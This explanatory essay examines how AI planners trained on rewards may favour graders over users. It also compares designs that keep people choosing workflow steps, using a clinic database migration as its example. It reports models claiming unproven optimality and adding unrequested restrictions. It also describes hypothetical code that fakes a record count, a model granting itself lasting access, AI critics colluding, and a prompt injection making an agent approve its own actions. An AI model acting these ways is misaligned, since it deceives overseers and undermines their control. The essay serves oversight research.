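Teun van der Weij and colleagues present a general framework for these pressures, called Trait Selection Decomposition, in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026). It predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as reward-seeking. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar hypothesis with a toy mathematical model. In that model, reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate by the end if training is varied enough.

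The prediction suggests that specialised and general planners would develop different faults. A planner trained only on database migrations might pick up a habit specific to that work, such as asking for too much access, which an expert could look for. A general planner, trained on thousands of kinds of work, would be more likely to learn to predict its grader, which is harder to detect by reading any one plan.

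A reward-seeking planner wouldn't necessarily have a hidden long-term goal. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* compares reward-seekers with "schemers", which pursue reward only because it serves some further aim. A schemer needs extra reasoning to decide when to stop pursuing reward. If the model never uses that reasoning in training, the reasoning may disappear, leaving an ordinary reward-seeker. On this argument, training is more likely to make a planner care about its score than about controlling the clinic's records. The planner could still seek lasting access if it expected that to improve its score.

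### Whether trained planners slant ordinary plans

None of these experiments shows whether planners trained on approval or success slant the plans they write in ordinary use. Wen and colleagues studied answers and short programs. Farquhar and colleagues built settings that rewarded cheating, and Højmark and colleagues gave models false beliefs and then created a conflict. A model that breaks a promise under those conditions may still write a sound migration plan for a clinic.

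Højmark and colleagues' method could be adapted to test whether a planner favors what graders reward over what users want. Researchers would teach one copy of the planner that graders reward the fewest stray records while users want the fewest permissions, and teach another copy the reverse. They would then ask both for ordinary plans and count the permissions that never expire. If the first copy's plans contained many more than the second's, the planner would be favoring what graders reward. Running the same test on planners trained by imitation, approval and success would show whether the training signal affected the result.

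Until someone has that evidence, a simpler explanation for many unfamiliar steps is that a planner trained on success may just plan better. Over thousands of simulated migrations, it might have found that checking a particular field before the export prevents errors that most administrators discover too late. Its draft would look odd to the manager but still be the best available. Tan and colleagues' results support this explanation, since procedures revised after failed attempts helped far more than the models' first drafts. Wen and colleagues also got more correct answers when they rewarded correctness itself. A designer who rejected all training on results would lose these improvements, perhaps to avoid a slant that the planner didn't have.

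This is a good reason to use results in training when the score covers most of what people care about. A developer could, for example, count every permission still active a month after the migration as a failure, and training would discourage the seventh step. But someone has to think of the problem before adding it to the score. If a plan affects the clinic in ways nobody has thought to measure, a developer can't tell from a high success rate in training whether an unfamiliar step is a better method or does unmeasured harm.

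## Ways to use model drafts while keeping the choice of steps with people

Even after reading a draft closely, the clinic manager can't always tell whether an unfamiliar step is a better method or a mistake, so a designer may prefer to limit how much the draft determines. Four designs do this, and each divides the decisions differently.

| Design | What the person decides | What the model decides | Who or what checks | Main cost |
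|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compiled strategy | The steps | How to carry out each step | Software checks that the code will run | Writing the steps |
| Permitted calls | What the plan may do, and its limits | The steps and their order | Software checks the draft and every call | Knowing what to permit |
| Joint planning | Which steps to edit, accept or take over | The first draft and later revisions | The person checks steps and results | The person's time |
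| Competing drafters | The goal, and which plan to use | The plans and the criticism of them | Other models look for faults | Several drafts to produce and compare |

### Compiling a person's own strategy

A person can write the outline and leave the detail to a model. In *Universal Deep Research*, Belcak and Molchanov (2025) describe an Nvidia system that works this way. It is built for "deep research", in which software searches many sources and writes a report. The user writes the research strategy as a list of steps in ordinary language, whereas most such tools follow a strategy their developers chose or let the model decide where to search next. A language model translates the list into a program, which runs the research. The program calls a model only for contained jobs such as summarising or ranking texts, and stores the results itself, so the system is close to a bounded design.

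The weak point is the model's translation of the strategy into code. When Belcak and Molchanov let models translate without constraints, every model they tried often took shortcuts, skipped steps or added restrictions that the user hadn't asked for. They almost eliminated this by making the model put a comment above each block of code to identify the step it carried out. Translating the whole strategy at once instead of one step at a time also helped. They observed this while building a prototype, not in a controlled comparison, and they warn that the code can still differ from what the user intended when the strategy is vague.

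The system doesn't check whether the user's strategy makes sense. Users can stop a run but can't redirect it. They found it tedious to write a good strategy, even when they liked having control. Belcak and Molchanov therefore recommend a library of strategies that users can adapt. The clinic's library might hold a migration plan written by a database specialist. The manager would then be accepting someone else's steps, but one expert review could serve many clinics, whereas every new model draft needs a separate review.

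The more detailed the outline, the more control the person keeps. If the manager writes only "move the appointments to the new database", the model chooses nearly everything. Even if the manager writes six steps, the model may choose what kind of account to use for loading the records. The manager should at least settle the decisions with lasting effects, such as who has access afterwards, but can leave details like the format of the export file to the model.

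### Drafting within a list of permitted calls

A person can instead let the model choose the steps but restrict what any step can do. *Call-Level Revision Contracts for LLM-Authored Workflows* (Jiang, Pan and Wu, 2026) describes a platform, used mainly to make images and videos, on which a model writes a short program for each job. The platform fixes which calls each program may make, its budget, and how many calls can run at once. A checker rejects the program before it starts if, for example, it contains a loop with no fixed limit. The program then runs in a sealed environment with no network connection or passwords, and separate software authorises each call to an outside service.

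Two models each wrote programs for 60 tasks, and 110 of the 120 programs passed the checker. The other ten were all rejected because of loops, though eight of them did have a limit in a form the checker didn't recognise. Jiang and colleagues also ran 20 programs with real AI services, half of them repaired after an earlier failure. Eighteen did what the task required according to a scoring rubric, but three human judges, who agreed on every program, passed only 16.

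Limits on a plan can prevent certain kinds of harm, but they don't ensure that the plan is good. The checker can't detect when a program leaves out something the job needs. Jiang and colleagues deleted the review step from eight programs, and the checker accepted all eight. It also accepted a program that could handle at most five camera shots, although the test job had six.

The "revision contract" covers programs that fail partway through. Suppose a program has paid for three images when the fourth request fails. The model rewrites the program, but the platform rejects any rewrite that removes or alters the three completed calls. A second check, during the run, catches changes that appear only once the program has calculated its inputs. Jiang and colleagues tested this by telling a model to change a brand colour that fed into a completed call. All 20 rewrites passed the first check, and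 the second check stopped them all.

Models often changed the frozen calls unless the prompt listed them. Of 12 final rewrites, 3 were acceptable when the prompt contained only the error message, compared with 8 of 12 when it also listed the frozen calls. A clinic could protect approved steps in the same way. If the manager had accepted the first four steps and asked for a new fifth, software could confirm that the first four hadn't changed, so the manager wouldn't have to reread them.

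### Planning together

Joint planning lets the person help choose individual steps before and during the work. In *Magentic-UI*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025) describe joint planning in the browser agent that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues later studied. The model drafts a list of steps, which the user can edit, send back or accept. Nothing runs until the user accepts the plan, and any new plan also needs approval.

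A separate "action guard" covers risky actions. Developers label each type of action as never, always or possibly irreversible. The software carries out never-irreversible actions without asking, asks the user about always-irreversible ones, and has a model decide whether to ask about possibly irreversible ones.

Mozannar and colleagues tested how much a simulated user could help an agent on 162 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of questions that can require web browsing, files and code. The agent, running on GPT-4o, solved 30.3% of the tasks alone. It solved 51.9% with help from a simulated user that had notes on each task, and 42.6% when the simulated user had no notes but ran on a stronger model. The notes included a human-written plan, and the simulated user could also answer the question itself if the agent gave no answer. The experiment therefore shows that a knowledgeable partner helps,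 but it doesn't show how much of the gain came from better plans.

Mozannar and colleagues also watched 12 people use the system. Participants often edited the plans, usually to add their own preferences, but some found that the agent ignored their changes. The agents often did more in a step than its description called for. Mozannar and colleagues expect editing to become too much work as plans grow longer, and suggest pointing users to the steps that most need their attention.

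Joint planning also needs protection against a model that approves its own work. Mozannar and colleagues tried 24 attacks on Magentic-UI, and none succeeded with the normal safeguards on. With the safeguards off, instructions hidden in a web page could make the agent log in to its own control screen and approve actions in the user's place.

*Cocoa* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2024), a document editor for researchers, also lets the user take over a step. An agent proposes a plan, and the user assigns each step to the agent or to themselves. The user can run one step at a time, correct its result, and change the rest of the plan in response.

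In a laboratory study, 16 researchers compared Cocoa with a chatbot that used the same agent. They rated Cocoa easier to steer, with a median of 4 out of 5 compared with 3 for the chatbot. Ratings for ease of use and general usefulness didn't differ significantly.

Participants left most of the proposed steps as they were. Across plans with 86 completed steps, they edited 28, added 12 and deleted 4. Feng and colleagues hadn't planted any bad steps, so the few deletions don't show how many bad steps people would miss. Most participants also gave every step to the agent, partly because they were curious about what it could do. Seven of them then used Cocoa for a week on their own projects and kept more steps for themselves, often those involving strategy, close reading or the main idea of the research.

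Cocoa automatically replaces later steps when an edit makes them out of date, which it did 14 times in the laboratory study. This saves effort, but someone who corrects one step may then have to check several new ones. In a similar system, the clinic manager could fix how the second step handles the "room" field and find that every later step has changed.

### Competing drafters and critics

In Drexler's open agency model, separate AI systems draft, criticise and carry out plans, and others monitor the work so that people can revise the plan. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, a later essay in Drexler's newsletter AI Prospects, states explicitly that people choose the plan, with advice from models that compete to find problems. Drexler also considers a poorly explained plan a good candidate for rejection, so a manager could reject the seventh step without being able to say what was wrong with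 it.

Choosing among finished plans still gives a person limited control. Picking one plan out of eight conveys no more information than answering three yes-or-no questions, and a migration plan involves far more than three decisions. Sending a plan back with comments on particular steps can convey much more.

One objection is that the critics may share errors. Drexler's model separates roles, but one capable AI model could fill all of them, and copies of the same model are likely to miss the same things. Suppose each critic has a 30% chance of missing the problem with the access step. If their errors are independent, the chance that five critics all miss it is about 0.2%. If half the time either all of them miss it or none does, and their errors are otherwise independent, the chance rises to about 15%. Adding more critics barely reduces it.

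A more serious worry is that capable systems might collude against the people they are supposed to help. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* replies that collusion becomes harder with more systems, greater differences in their histories and objectives, and fewer ways for them to communicate. It is also harder when one defector can expose the rest. Designers can arrange most of these conditions and often have practical reasons to do so. For example, critics with different training are more likely to find different mistakes.

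This argument comes from game theory and has no experimental support. Very capable systems might coordinate without communicating if each could predict what the others would do, which would be especially easy for copies of one model. The more immediate problem with today's drafting models is that they may all share the same biases without any coordination.

### When a second drafter helps

In the setter model, a single drafter can push a plan as far towards its own preference as the approver will accept. A second drafter can weaken that power only if its preferences differ from the first's.

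On the clinic's scale, the manager wants 0 units of lasting access and would accept up to 4 to avoid cancelling the migration. Negative numbers stand for plans that lock the new database so tightly that the clinic's staff can't correct an appointment. The manager dislikes −3 as much as +3. Two drafters each submit a plan, and the manager picks the one closer to 0.

Suppose one drafter favours +3, the other favours −3, and both care only about which plan the clinic uses. If the first offers 3, the second can win with −2. The first would rather have 1 than −2, so it offers 1. Each keeps moving closer to 0 to beat the other, until both offer 0.

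If both drafters favour +3, they both offer 3. Either plan gives the result they favour, so neither drafter has a reason to offer less. The second draft therefore gives the manager no extra control.

A drafter that favours +1 partly helps against one that favours +3. It offers 1 and wins, because the other drafter could beat it only by offering less than 1, which would be even further from +3.

Models with habits but no goals wouldn't adjust their proposals in response to another model's. A second draft could still help the manager notice that access is something to decide.

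| What the drafters favour | Access if they adjust to each other | Access if they only have habits |
|---|---|---|
| +3 and −3 | 0 | 3 or −3, but the drafts visibly disagree |
| +3 and +1 | 1 | 1, and the drafts visibly disagree |
| +3 and +3 | 3 | 3, and the step looks standard |

The result also changes if drafters care about winning. Two human consultants competing for a contract might undercut each other down to 0 even if both would like +3. A developer could create similar competition by rewarding a model each time a manager chose its plan. But this trains the model for approval, which can teach it to write plans that only look close to 0.

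A clinic that wants a useful second opinion should therefore look for a model with different tendencies. A model from another company might have them, though similar training could have given it the same ones. It may be easier to ask the same model for a second plan that uses as few permissions as possible. If the model takes its goal from the prompt, as Drexler expects, the new draft should leave out the seventh step, and the manager can ask what the clinic would lose without it.

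### Checking that the approved method was used

Choosing a good plan isn't enough if a model carries out a step in some other way and gets a result that looks right. Plan-compliance scores don't catch this because they cover only the kinds of steps and their order.

*DecompGym* (Cheng, Ye and colleagues, 2026) measured how often checks on results miss this problem. Twelve models wrote programs to solve 81 optimisation problems, such as cutting pieces to order from as little stock material as possible. The instructions prescribed a method that splits each problem into a main problem and smaller ones that exchange information with it. Software checked that each program ran and that its answer was valid and within 1% of the best possible. A separate model, GPT-6 Astra, then audited the code to see whether it followed the prescribed method and made no unproved claims.

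The audit rejected 108 of 1,429 attempts, and 93 of those would have passed every check on the output. In 96 of the 108, the program reported its answer as optimal without proof. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote 92 of these 96 programs, so the fault was largely specific to that model. Without the audit, 66 of its 81 first attempts would have counted as successful, instead of 46.

In one of these cases, Claude Sonnet 5's program met its orders with 87 pieces of stock, the true minimum. But it had considered only the cutting patterns it had generated, and hadn't ruled out a better result from other patterns. After an explanation of the fault, the model wrote a second program that also needed 87 pieces, but checked that number against a proven lower limit before calling it optimal. The two programs gave identical outputs, so the difference was visible only in the code.

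Leaving a claim unproven could cause trouble in the clinic, even if it seems harmless when the answer is correct. Suppose a model writes the code for the fifth step, which is supposed to count the records in the new database. The code could instead subtract the 300 duplicates from the original 40,000. It would then report the expected number, 39,700, even if half the appointments had failed to load.

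The audit helped with repairs as well as detection. When a model received an explanation of why the audit had rejected its program, its next attempt succeeded in 41 of 44 cases. When it was told only that its answer wasn't good enough, its next attempt succeeded in 25 of 64. This suggests that a critic of the clinic's plan should point to the faulty step instead of scoring the whole plan.

The audit's accuracy is uncertain. Cheng and colleagues read the reasons for every rejection but didn't check the accepted programs by hand, so the audit may have missed other violations. GPT-6 Astra was also one of the twelve models tested, so it audited its own work. It passed every problem on its first attempt. It may have deserved those results, but it could also have overlooked its own mistakes.

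### Three ways for lasting access to get in

The clinic's script could end up with permanent administrator access in three ways. A draft could list the access as a seventh step. A model could grant it without listing it, while carrying out another step such as loading the records. Or the migration could use a temporary account that nobody closes.

None of the experiments planted a step like this, so the table shows what each design should do, not what researchers have observed.

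| Safeguard | Listed as a seventh step | Granted during another step | Account never closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiled strategy | Absent unless the manager writes it | Visible only in the code | Happens if the manager forgets to include closing it |
| Permitted calls | Blocked if the list excludes it | Blocked if the list excludes it | Allowed unless accounts must have an end date |
| Joint planning | Visible, but the manager has to object | The action guard may ask | Easy to miss, because no step mentions it |
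| Competing drafters | Exposed if another draft leaves it out | Not visible in any draft | Exposed if another draft includes closing it |
| Method audit | Allowed, because the manager approved it | Exposed if the auditor notices it | Allowed if the approved plan never mentions closing it |

Only the list of permitted calls can stop a grant of access that nobody has noticed. But the list has to be precise. If the migration needs a new account, the list must allow some change to permissions, so the clinic also needs a rule that every permission granted this way expires.

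Joint planning is less dependable here. Because someone can revoke access later, a developer might label granting it as only possibly irreversible. A model would then decide whether to ask the manager. Even if it asked, the manager would probably approve, since people approve nearly all requests of this kind.

Human-authored plans can also leave an account open. None of the manager's own six steps closes the account that loads the records. A model's draft might include that step, and the manager could find the omission by comparing the two plans. A model's draft can therefore improve a person's plan while the person still chooses the steps.

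The clinic could combine several of these safeguards. The manager would write the steps, compare them with a model's draft, and let a model fill in the details using only permitted calls. Every new account would expire after a week unless someone renewed it, and an auditor would compare the finished code with the steps. Someone who understands database permissions would have to write the list of permitted calls and the expiry rule, but the clinic could reuse both for later migrations. If the clinic relied on approval alone, the manager would need that expertise for every new draft.
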